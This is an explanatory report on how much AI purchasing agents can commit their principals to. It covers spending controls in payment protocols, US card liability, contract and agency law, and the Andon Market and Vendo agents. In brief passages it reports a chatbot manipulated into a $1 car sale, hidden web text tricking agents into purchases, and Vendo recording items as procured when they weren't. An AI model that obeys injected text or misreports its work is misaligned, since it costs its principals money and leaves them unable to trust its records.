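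Under these rules, a seller can still hold a customer to the $1,188 plan if it discloses the twelve-month term and obtains proper consent. The rules are meant to ensure that a person sees the terms before agreeing, but an agent may read "twelve-month commitment" beside the button and click anyway. Many of the protections also cover only consumers, so a company that uses agents can't count on them.

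Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 19, 2026, sellers have had to offer an online withdrawal function. If a subscription begins with a trial, the 14 days start when the trial starts. In a 2023 case about the tutoring platform Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer gets no second withdrawal period when the trial becomes a paid plan, unless the seller failed to make the later price clear. For a clearly priced 14-day trial, the EU right adds almost nothing to the right to cancel under the trial's own terms.

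### Robinhood's agent credit card

Robinhood launched a credit card for agents alongside its agentic trading accounts in May 2026. The agent gets the number of a virtual card attached to the customer's Robinhood Gold Card. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the customer can either approve each purchase in the app or turn approvals off, which requires a monthly limit.

The monthly limit applies to each period separately, with no cap on the agent's total spending. A limit of $500 a month allows $6,000 over a year. The limit restricts charges but doesn't record later obligations, so the twelve-month software plan would use $99 of it each month instead of $1,188 at the start. Because this is a credit card, an agent with no cash can spend up to the limit, and the principal must pay the bill.

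Approving each purchase is safer if the customer reads the seller's terms as well as the amount. A customer who approves a $1 trial fee without reading further may also be approving the plan that follows the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that customers can instead ask to be notified when an agent's purchase exceeds a chosen amount, but the notification comes too late for them to refuse the purchase.

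### AP2 mandates

AP2 is an open protocol for agent payments that Google introduced in 2025. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed permissions that a seller or a payment company can verify. If the principal is present, they sign a mandate for the exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate that sets conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software, not a language model, to check the closed mandate against the conditions.

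AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several kinds of limits. An amount range applies to each payment. A recurrence condition restricts how often the agent can use the mandate, for example once a month and at most twelve times. A budget caps the total of all payments under the mandate. To apply it, the software adds the new amount to the amounts in earlier closed mandates and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget.

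The budget limits total payments, but it doesn't count later obligations. If the mandate has a budget of $1,000 and the agent starts the free trial, the trial adds $0 to the total. If each monthly charge then needs a new closed mandate, the software approves ten payments, totaling $990, and refuses the eleventh, but the principal still owes the remaining $198. If the seller instead charges stored card details without a new mandate, the later payments don't count toward the total.

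AP2 lets others define new conditions, so someone could add a limit on the full price of a contract. Such a limit would work only if sellers stated the full price in a form the software could read.

Principals should also check whether a budget is in dollars or cents. In AP2's sample payment, 19900 means $199.00, but its sample budget is written as 1000.00, and the budget's definition doesn't specify the unit. If a principal enters 100000 and means cents, software that reads the number as dollars will allow $100,000 instead of $1,000.

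### Shared payment tokens

OpenAI and Stripe use shared payment tokens for purchases through AI agents. A token lets one seller charge a customer's stored payment method without seeing the card number. The agent sets the token's maximum to the transaction's total price and can revoke the token at any time, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*.

For a single purchase, the token's maximum limits the total charge more tightly than a card's limit does. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* defines the maximum as the most the seller can capture, so a fee added after approval counts towards it. Once the seller has collected that amount, the token stops working and its status becomes "consumed", according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*.

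Stripe has also been adding tokens for repeated payments. The documentation for its software library, *Class*, includes an interval after which a token's limit resets. A $99 token that resets monthly allows up to $99 of spending each month, so the total it allows depends on its expiry date, which is optional.

Tokens don't record later obligations either. If the agent pays for the first month of the software plan with a one-time $99 token, the seller can't charge it again, but the principal still owes $1,089.

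The payment behind a token may be a loan. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in installments, are adopting the tokens. An agent could then pay a seller in full and stay within the token's limit while its principal owes the lender for months.

### x402 and Fireblocks

x402 is a protocol for small payments between programs, named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required". A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment in a digital currency, usually one tied to the dollar, and the website delivers what the agent asked for.

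Fireblocks, which stores digital assets for companies, offers software for x402 payments. Its guide warns that the agent software has no spending limit of its own and will pay whatever the merchant asks if the money is available. The principal has to set limits on Fireblocks' servers, where the agent can't change them. These can cap each payment, for example at $1, and total spending per hour or day.

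The total limit is the balance of the agent's "vault", or account. With $200 in the vault and a daily limit of $50, the agent can spend at most $200 before the next top-up. If the principal tops up the vault to $200 every week, the agent can spend about $10,400 a year.

An x402 seller has no stored card to charge again next month, but some payments let the seller choose the final amount up to a maximum. Fireblocks recommends fixed amounts when the principal can't trust the website. The transfers are irreversible, so the principal can't dispute a mistaken payment as they could a card charge. The vault's balance and daily limit also restrict only what the vault pays. If the agent uses $1 from the vault to start a trial and accepts terms that require $99 a month by invoice, neither will reflect the $99.

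### Several cards, one budget

| Tool | Limit per payment | Limit per period | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe virtual card | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the card's lifetime |
| Robinhood agent card | Approval of each purchase | Monthly | Only the credit limit of the main card |
| AP2 mandate | Yes | On the number of payments | Yes, for each mandate |
| Shared payment token | The token's maximum | If the token resets | The token's maximum, if it doesn't reset |
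| x402 with Fireblocks | Yes | Hourly or daily | The vault's balance |

Each of these limits applies to a single card, mandate, token or vault, so a principal who has several can exceed the budget without breaking any limit. For example, if a principal with a monthly budget of $1,000 gives each of five agents a card with a $300 monthly limit, the agents can spend $1,500 a month between them.

Stripe says that a limit on a cardholder applies to all of that cardholder's cards, so the principal can put all five cards under one cardholder with a limit of $1,000. This is only a partial remedy, because businesses can also let an agent create cards and cardholders itself, according to Stripe's guide for agents. An agent with that permission could create a new cardholder outside the $1,000 limit. Each new card has a default limit of $500 a day, so the agent could spend $5,000 a day with ten new cards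 if the account held enough money.

A cardholder limit also doesn't cover what the agents buy through tokens, bank transfers or cloud accounts, so the principal has to add up those purchases separately.

### When an agent's charge counts as unauthorized

US law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorized charges, but a charge by a principal's own agent will rarely qualify as unauthorized. For credit cards, Regulation Z caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. It defines unauthorized use as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A principal who gives an agent a card to make purchases has given it authority to use the card.

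A cardholder probably owes what an agent charges to the card even if the agent disobeys a spending limit. In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 case, a cardholder had lent a card to a business associate with instructions to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder had authorized the use and was responsible for the charges. A principal who gives an AI agent a spending limit would likely be in the same position. An AI agent isn't a legal person, but that wouldn't help the principal much, because the issuer could argue that the principal had made the purchase using software.

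For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E is more explicit. If a consumer gives someone a card or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if the person exceeds their permission. A principal who disconnects a misbehaving agent should therefore also notify the bank.

With a credit card, notifying the bank may not be enough to end liability for later charges, so it is safer to delete the agent's card as well. In 1983 the Utah Supreme Court held a cardholder liable for charges her estranged husband made after she had told the bank to stop accepting them, because he still had a card in his name. Regulation E lets consumers stop a recurring bank transfer by telling the bank at least three business days ahead, but they still owe any debt the transfer was meant to pay.

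If a thief copies the card number from an agent's files and uses it, the charge is unauthorized. A charge is harder to classify when hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying something, because the agent has permission to use the card and the fraudster never uses it. The issuer could treat the purchase as authorized, as banks often do when a fraudster persuades a customer to send money.

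Robinhood's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for transactions an agent makes under the customer's instructions. Companies have less legal protection than individuals, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, and a company that gets ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give up the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized charges.

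An AP2 mandate might strengthen the principal's case. Payment companies are supposed to check the mandate's conditions, which makes it harder for them to argue that a purchase outside those conditions appeared authorized. AP2 treats signed mandates as evidence in disputes but doesn't specify how disputes should be decided.

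## Contracts an agent signs and invoices due later

An agent can create a debt without a card or a trading account. If it has an email address, it can order $6,000 of candles from a supplier who delivers first and sends an invoice payable in 30 days. The order doesn't go through a bank or card network, so limits on cards and mandates don't stop it. Contract law determines whether the principal must pay, and the amount depends largely on the terms the agent accepted.

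### Electronic agents in US law

A program has no legal capacity, but US lawmakers dealt with contracts made through programs long before language models. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that a person uses to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one. Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably qualify.

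Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Massachusetts Legislature, *Automated transactions; contracts*). An electronic agent can also form one with a person. According to the official comments on UETA, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. The comments treat what a person's software does as the person's own act, as when a computer orders goods based on inventory data.

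The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which matters most in New York. A contract can't be denied legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (text from Justia). The act doesn't define when an action is attributable.

These laws remove only the objection that a machine made the contract, so other defenses, such as fraud and mistake, remain. UETA has a rule for errors, but it is little help to the principal of an AI agent. If a person buying from a company's automated system types 1,000 instead of 100, and the system offers no chance to correct the order, the person can escape the contract by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods unused. UETA's comments limit this right to human errors. If a shop's agent orders 1,000 boxes instead of 100, the shop usually has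 to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps the side that made the mistake unless the other side had reason to know of it.

In an example from Proskauer, a user asks an agent for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a pair from the UK for £250. The seller has received an ordinary order at its usual price. The user may be responsible for the contract and might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. But developers' terms tend to disclaim responsibility for what their products do, and some require the user to compensate the developer for claims arising from their use.

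### Actual and apparent authority

When a human employee makes a deal, US courts distinguish between the authority the employee actually has and the authority the employee appears to have. Actual authority is the permission the employer has given. If a shop's owner tells the manager to buy up to $1,000 of inventory a month, the manager has actual authority to buy only that much.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider can reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done. If an owner gives someone the title of store manager, a company email address and a login for a supplier's ordering site, the supplier has good reason to think that person can order stock. If the manager then exceeds a spending limit by ordering $6,000 of candles, the owner still owes the supplier the full amount and can only take up the breach with the manager.

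Apparent authority has to come from the principal, not from the agent's own claims. It also covers only what someone in the role usually does. Store managers often order stock but rarely sign three-year leases, so a landlord would have reason to check with the store's owner. California also generally requires written authority for anyone who signs a lease of more than a year on someone else's behalf.

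These rules may not apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. This probably makes the principal's position worse. A shop owner can sometimes disown a deal that a human manager had no authority to make. But if the agent is a tool, its order is the principal's own order, which is harder to disown, and the supplier can hold the principal to what a reasonable reader would take the message to mean.

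A human agent who makes an unauthorized deal may also have to compensate the supplier personally. An AI agent can't owe anything, so the supplier can pursue only the principal.

### Why a private budget doesn't bind suppliers

In *Watteau v Fenwick*, an English case from 1893, the owner of a beerhouse had forbidden the manager to buy cigars. The manager bought some anyway, on credit, from a supplier who had never heard of the owner. The court made the owner pay. Lawyers have criticized the decision ever since, because nothing the owner did misled the supplier, but the *Restatement* has a similar rule about secret limits. The cardholder who lent out a credit card with a private limit of $500 lost for a similar reason.

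The main argument for holding the principal to the order is that only the principal can see the budget and enforce it. If suppliers were bound by budgets they couldn't see, a principal could accept every order that turned out well and escape the others by producing an internal rule afterwards. Suppliers would then have to confirm even small orders with a person. The counterargument is that a supplier who takes a large order from unfamiliar software could phone to check it. Courts can consider this when they decide what the supplier could reasonably believe, and they are more likely to do so for an unusual order than for a routine one.

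The result changes if the supplier has notice of the agent's limits. Suppose the shop writes to the candle supplier that any order above $2,000 needs the owner's signed approval. If the supplier then ships $6,000 of candles on the agent's word alone, it can't reasonably claim it believed the agent had authority. The notice has to reach someone who handles orders before the order arrives, for example through the form that opens the supplier account. A line in the agent's system prompt doesn't count as notice, because the supplier never sees it.

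A principal can also undo its own notice. If the owner keeps paying invoices for $3,000 without complaint, the supplier may reasonably conclude that the $2,000 limit no longer applies. And an owner who learns of an unauthorized order but sells the candles anyway has approved it after the fact, which lawyers call ratification.

Telling suppliers about a limit on each order works better than telling them the total budget. Suppose ten suppliers know that the agent may spend at most $10,000 a month, and each receives an order for $6,000. Each order looks acceptable because the supplier can't see the other nine, so the principal could owe $60,000. If the suppliers had instead been told of a $1,000 limit per order, the principal could owe at most $10,000 for one order with each of them.

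Sometimes the circumstances alone warn the other party that a deal wasn't intended. In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told the site's chatbot to agree with everything and to call each answer a legally binding offer, then asked to buy a new Tahoe for $1. The chatbot agreed. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and the visitor would have had trouble convincing a court that anyone had meant to sell a large SUV for a dollar. A seller gets no such warning when an agent overpays by 20 percent.

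### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, shows that a company gains little by blaming its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid full fare and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

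Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada's actual policy appeared on another page of the same website, and the chatbot's answer linked to that page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. A shop that publishes its agent's spending limit on its website may have the same problem, because a supplier who has received the agent's order has little reason to look for the limit.

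The decision isn't binding on other courts, and it doesn't establish that a chatbot's promise forms a contract. It rests on negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. But a California law in effect since January 2026 similarly bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

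### Ether at 250 times the market price

In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, two programs made contracts without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, and most of the orders to buy and sell ether disappeared. Quoine's software then began to force-close the positions of customers trading on margin by buying ether at whatever price was available.

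B2C2's program sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In February 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by four judges to one. Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible, but Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake because the buyers would never have agreed to such a price. That argument required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer knew and believed when writing the software. The programmer had included the price of 10 bitcoin as a fallback in case market data ran out, not as a trap for confused buyers, so the majority upheld the contracts.

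Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades because any reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognized a fundamental error. His view would better protect the principal of an agent that pays far too much. Under the majority's view, the principal might have to pay 250 times the market price if the seller's software accepted the order before any person noticed.

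The majority's method depends on both programs having followed fixed rules. Developers of a language model don't choose its response to each situation in advance, so a court would have trouble finding the relevant intention in the programmer's mind. The court might look at what the principal knew when setting up the agent, but the Singapore judges didn't have to decide this.

### The UN's model law on automated contracts

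The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. The model law covers contracts made with AI (UN Information Service, 2024) and directly addresses unexpected behavior. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Without such an agreement, Article 7 of the text published by UNCITRAL attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also bars anyone from denying attribution solely because "the outcome was unexpected".

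Under an exception in Article 8, a supplier can't rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it. If an agent exceeds a private budget by ordering $6,000 of candles, the exception doesn't apply, because the order looks normal to the supplier and so the second condition isn't met.

Businesses can also write their own rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a European Law Institute draft of standard terms for this purpose, which the Institute had not approved as of the May 2026 version. A principal and a regular supplier could use such terms to agree that the agent's orders bind the principal only up to a stated amount. This is a stronger form of notice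 because the supplier has signed it.

### What the principal owes after backing out

A principal that discovers an unwanted contract can perform it or back out. If it backs out without a right to cancel, the other side can claim damages. These should leave it as well off as if the principal had performed:

damages = value of the promised payments + extra costs caused by the breach − costs saved − losses it could reasonably have avoided

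The last term reflects the duty to mitigate. If the supplier could easily have sold the candles to someone else, it can't leave them in a warehouse for a year and then bill the shop for the whole order. "Duty" is slightly misleading, since a supplier that does nothing pays no penalty but recovers less.

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Many suppliers' terms instead require a customer who breaches the contract to pay the supplier's legal fees too. In a dispute over a small order, these fees can be larger than the damages.

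### Goods on net 30 terms

Under net 30 terms, an invoice is due 30 days after its date, which is often the date of delivery. Suppose a shop agent with $1,000 orders 500 candles at $12 each on these terms. The agent pays nothing that day. By the time the $6,000 is due, the shop may have sold enough candles to pay it.

If the owner cancels before the candles leave the warehouse, the cost depends on what the supplier can do with them:

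- If the supplier resells them for $10 each and spends $150 on finding the new buyer, the shop owes the $1,000 difference in price plus the $150.
- If the supplier has more candles than customers, the new buyer doesn't replace the lost sale, because the supplier could have served both. It can claim its lost profit instead. If each candle costs $7 to make and ship, that is $5 a candle, or $2,500.
- If the supplier has already printed the shop's name on the candles and nobody else wants them, the shop owes the full $6,000.

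Once the shop has accepted the delivery, it owes the full price in every case. Under some contracts, it also owes interest on late payments. At 1.5 percent a month, the interest is $90 for each month the shop is late.

Debts from repeated orders accumulate because the first invoice takes so long to fall due. An agent that receives $1,500 of stock every week has had five deliveries by day 28. At that point the agent has paid nothing and the shop owes $7,500, although no single order exceeded $1,500.

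Suppliers usually want information about a customer's finances before they grant such credit, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Model Credit Application and Terms and Conditions* (2026) recommends, but new shops can get it too. Faire, an online wholesale marketplace, gives new shops up to $20,000 to spend on stock and 60 days to pay, according to its article *Overcoming “too good to be true”*. The application takes less than ten minutes. Faire also offers a revolving credit account, which a shop can use again as it repays. An agent with a $1,000 balance and access to $20,000 of credit could owe 20 times its cash in an afternoon.

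### Minimum purchases

A minimum-purchase contract commits a customer to buying at least a set amount over some period, usually in return for a lower price. If the agent agrees to buy at least $2,000 of coffee a month for two years, the shop will owe at least $48,000, even if it turns out to need only $500 of coffee a month.

After six months the shop has paid $12,000, and the owner wants to stop. The shop has promised to buy another $36,000 of coffee. Under an ordinary contract, the coffee roaster can claim roughly its lost profit. If it earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales, that is $10,800. The amount is lower if the roaster can sell the coffee to a customer it couldn't otherwise have served.

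The contract may instead have a take-or-pay clause, which requires the customer to take the coffee or pay for it anyway. US courts have often treated the payment as one of two ways to perform the contract, not as damages for breaking it. The roaster then has no duty to mitigate its losses and can claim the whole $36,000. An AWS savings plan works similarly.

The two coffee contracts could have the same price, minimum and first invoice, but the cost of leaving differs by more than $25,000.

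### Service contracts that renew themselves

Business service contracts often renew for another full term unless the customer gives notice well before the end. Suppose an agent hires a cleaning company for a shop at $400 a month from January 1. The contract runs for a year and renews for another unless the shop gives 60 days' written notice. The shop owes $4,800 in total if the agent gives notice by November 1, and $9,600 if it doesn't.

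An owner who notices the contract in late January of its second year has 11 months left at $400 a month, or $4,400. If the cleaning company saves $250 a month in wages and supplies by not coming, it loses $150 a month, so backing out costs the owner $1,650 on top of January's $400. The company can claim even less if it can fill the free hours with work it would otherwise have had to turn down.

Some states' rules on automatic renewal protect businesses as well as consumers. In New York, a company that services a customer's property generally can't enforce an automatic renewal unless it reminds the customer, in person or by certified mail, 15 to 30 days before the deadline for giving notice. A mailed reminder offers little protection if the contract gives an address where nobody works.

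The agent has to remember the deadline for ten months, and agents forget things. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff and then forgot it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that a worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. A principal should put renewal dates in a calendar that doesn't depend on the agent.

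### Cancellation fees

A cancellation fee sets in advance the price of backing out of a contract. Suppose the agent books a hall for the shop's launch party for $8,000. The contract lets the shop cancel for $2,000 until 30 days before the party and for $6,000 after that. If the contract makes the fee the only remedy, canceling can never cost the shop more than $6,000.

US courts enforce a hall's cancellation fee if it was a reasonable estimate of the hall's likely loss, but not if its purpose was to punish the customer. A fee of $20,000 for canceling an $8,000 booking would almost certainly fail. If the fee is valid, many courts let the hall keep all of it, even if someone else rents the hall for the same evening.

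A cancellation fee can therefore cost more than ordinary damages would. If the hall rents the evening to another customer for $7,000, it has lost only $1,000. Without a cancellation clause, the shop would owe about that much, because the hall has a duty to mitigate its losses, but with the clause it owes $6,000. The extra cost may still be worthwhile for the principal when an agent is signing, because the worst case is a fixed figure that software can check against the budget beforehand.

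### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Standard terms often include one, even when the price is low. For example, the agent might rent a stall at a street fair for $300 and accept terms that require the shop to indemnify the organizer against any claim connected with the stall.

If all goes well, the shop owes $300 and the indemnity costs nothing. But suppose a shelf falls on a visitor, who wins $300,000 from the organizer in court, and the organizer spends $80,000 on lawyers. The shop then owes $380,000 on top of the stall fee, though nothing about the $300 payment would have caused a spending control to block it.

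The owner can withdraw before the fair and lose only the $300. After the accident, withdrawing doesn't help, because an indemnity normally still covers events that happened before the contract ended. The organizer's duty to mitigate doesn't help much either, because the organizer must handle the claim sensibly but can't reduce the visitor's injuries.

The indemnity is unlimited unless the contract sets a maximum, like the possible losses on the onion contract and the uncovered call. Unlike those losses, accidents like this one are routinely covered by insurers. A principal could allow an agent to accept indemnities only for risks that an existing policy covers, up to the policy's limit.

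### The lease on Andon Market

Andon Market opened in April 2026, with Luna running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The shop's largest known commitment is the lease, which Andon Labs signed. The rent is $7,500 a month and totals $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's $100,000 budget. If the whole budget went to rent, it would last 13 months, leaving $172,500 still to be paid.

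Reports differ on where the rent comes from. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the shop's backers will cover rent and operations for all three years, though it wrongly describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said the shop's margin covers the rent. Either way, the landlord can claim the rent from Andon Labs.

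Suppose Andon Labs closed the shop after one year. It would have paid $90,000, with $180,000 to go. Under California law, a landlord who ends the lease after the tenant leaves can claim the remaining rent minus whatever the tenant proves the landlord could reasonably have avoided losing. If it took four months to find a new tenant, who then paid $7,000 a month, the landlord would lose

4 × 7,500 + 20 × 500 = $40,000

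With, say, $8,000 for a broker, leaving would cost $48,000. In a weak market, with no new tenant, it could cost the full $180,000.

If the tenant has a reasonable right to sublet, a California lease can also let the landlord keep it in force and claim the rent each month as it falls due. Finding a replacement is then the tenant's job. An agent could advertise the space and interview candidates, but the principal would owe $7,500 every month until someone moved in.

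| Contract | Total cost if all goes well | Total cost if the principal withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Candles on net 30 terms | $6,000 | $1,150 to $6,000 before delivery |
| Coffee with a monthly minimum | $48,000 | After six months, $22,800, or $48,000 with a take-or-pay clause |
| Cleaning with automatic renewal | $4,800, with notice in time | One month into the second year, $6,850 |
| Hall with a cancellation fee | $8,000 | $2,000 or $6,000, depending on the date |
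| Stall with an indemnity | $300 | $300 before the fair, but $380,300 after the accident |
| Shop lease | $270,000 | After one year, $138,000 with a new tenant, or up to $270,000 without one |

The totals include payments made before the principal withdraws, but not legal fees or interest.

### What Luna committed to itself

Luna made many smaller commitments. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them after they finished, according to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna also hired a contractor to build furniture and shelves. Between the phone call and the payment, the painters had a claim that didn't appear in Luna's balance. If Luna had failed to pay, they would most likely have had a good case against Andon Labs, which had given Luna a phone line and a shop to decorate.

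Within five minutes of starting, Luna had written a job description and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to verify the business on job sites. An outsider who saw a verified company advertising a job had good reason to believe that Luna could act on its behalf. Apparent authority requires that the appearance of authority come from the principal, and here it did, because Andon Labs had supplied the documents.

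About two weeks after the shop opened, Luna published an account of its work, *On Running a Real Business*. It lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and deals to sell local artists' work on consignment. Luna wrote that no human had approved them first. Consignment suits an agent with a fixed budget because the artist normally owns the work until it sells, so the shop owes nothing for unsold pieces as long as it can return them undamaged. If Luna had bought $5,000 of art on net 30 terms, Andon Labs would have owed $5,000 whether or not the art sold.

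An AI agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases, which is consistent with Luna's account if Luna places small orders alone. But small orders can add up, and approval doesn't guarantee that large ones are sensible. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions "large unnecessary orders" among Luna's early mistakes.

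Reports also disagree about Luna's card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a corporate credit card, while a press report quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* describes a debit card for a bank account holding the $100,000. With a credit card, Andon Labs could owe more than the account holds.

Luna selected two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs employs. If each earned $22 an hour, they would cost about $91,500 a year, slightly more than the rent. The commitment is still much smaller than the lease, because California employers can usually end a job without owing future wages, unless they have promised otherwise. If the shop closed, what Andon Labs owed would depend on the terms of its pay guarantee. Stan reports that when Luna recommended dismissing the worker who kept arriving late, people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision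 and carried it out. As the employer, the company would also have faced any claim for unlawful dismissal.

An agent's notes may not show what it has ordered. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) described a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists gave requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded some items as procured when they weren't. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. If an agent made the opposite mistake and placed an order without recording it, the principal would receive an unexpected invoice.

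By September 2026 Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the lease began in April, Andon Labs still had about $225,000 of rent to pay.

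## Whether lenders and suppliers keep an agent's debts in check

An agent can't run up a debt alone. Someone has to ship the candles before the shop pays for them, or lend it the money for the shares. These businesses have their own reasons to be careful, so perhaps a principal can leave the job to them. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent can create a debt only if a creditor is willing to wait for payment.
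2. A creditor loses money if nobody pays.
3. Creditors therefore check a customer's identity and finances, and limit how much the customer can owe them.
4. So there is a maximum to what an agent can owe, even if its principal has no spending controls.

Lenders and suppliers do much to limit an agent's debts. For example, no bank will lend $10 million to an unknown program that emails a request. The principal still needs to know how high the limit is and which debts it covers.

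### Capability and power

The argument fits a wider view of how to keep AI under control. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, separates an AI system's capability from its power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment". Kapoor and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They would prevent a loss of control by limiting the power of capable systems, rather than by relying on powerful systems to have the right goals. One method is "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. They also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they expect regulation to help where market forces fall short.

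A credit limit is a clear example of a limit on an agent's power. A more capable agent may write a better loan application, but that doesn't change how much money its principal has. A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues more generally that many limits on AI systems are external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risks of advanced AI.

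A more immediate problem is that creditors can also increase the buying power of an agent with a budget. A principal who gives a shop agent $1,000 has decided how much it should be able to buy. If a wholesaler then offers the shop credit, the agent can buy more, possibly without any person at the shop knowing.

### Creditors who never agreed to lend

Some debts arise without a willing creditor. The visitor injured by a falling shelf at the street fair hadn't chosen to give the shop credit. The fair's organizer had agreed to an indemnity, but probably without checking whether the shop could pay $380,000. FXCM unintentionally lent its clients $276 million because it couldn't close their positions in time.

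Creditors can't limit an agent's contingent liabilities by refusing to lend. They can take other precautions, such as demanding more margin or proof of insurance, but only if someone has foreseen the loss. Creditors are therefore better able to limit ordinary loans and invoices than contingent liabilities, which can grow largest.

### Whose ability to pay counts

Suppose a restaurant company with $2 million in the bank gives an agent $1,000 to buy tableware. A supplier offers the company $50,000 of credit on net 30 terms after checking its finances. The agent orders $50,000 of plates, and the company pays the invoice on time.

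The supplier judged correctly that the company could pay, but the company has spent 50 times what it meant to. Creditors set limits to protect themselves from customers who don't pay, so they don't protect a principal who can pay but never wanted the plates.

Credit limits also tend to rise when a customer pays on time. A supplier may ask a new customer to pay in advance, allow $2,000 of credit after a few orders, and raise that to $10,000 after six months of punctual payment. An agent that always pays its invoices on time will therefore get more and more credit while its budget stays at $1,000. If the principal later replaces the model or changes its instructions, the new version inherits the higher limit.

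### Why sellers are easier to borrow from than banks

An unpaid bill costs a seller less than its face value. If a bank lends $12 at 10 percent interest, it gets back at most $13.20, so about 91 percent of such borrowers must repay in full for it to recover its money. A supplier whose $12 candles cost $7 to make and ship needs only about 58 percent of its customers to pay to break even. A software company spends almost nothing on each additional user, so it can offer free trials to anyone with a card.

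Sellers with high profit margins have good reason to grant credit that a bank would refuse. Cloud providers give credit almost by default because they bill after use. They may check a card and set a low initial quota, but they don't normally ask a new customer for financial accounts or bank statements.

High margins also make it cheaper for a supplier to forgive debt. AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill from $6,531 to $1,894, which would still have covered AWS's costs if they were below 29 cents per dollar originally billed.

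Forgiving an agent's runaway bill affects the incentives of both the customer and the provider. A customer who expects a refund has less reason to set a cap. A provider that forgives most of the bill but keeps enough to cover its costs loses nothing, even though it appears to bear the cost of the agent's mistake, so it has less reason to make caps the default. If providers had to write off the entire bill, they would have a strong reason to stop runaway usage early. The complaints and bad publicity that follow large bills also give them a reason to do so.

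A refund is also usually a favor. A provider may grant one to a hobbyist but refuse a large company, or refuse a customer who asks a second time. Until the provider agrees to reduce the bill, the principal is exposed to the full amount.

### Archegos in March 2021

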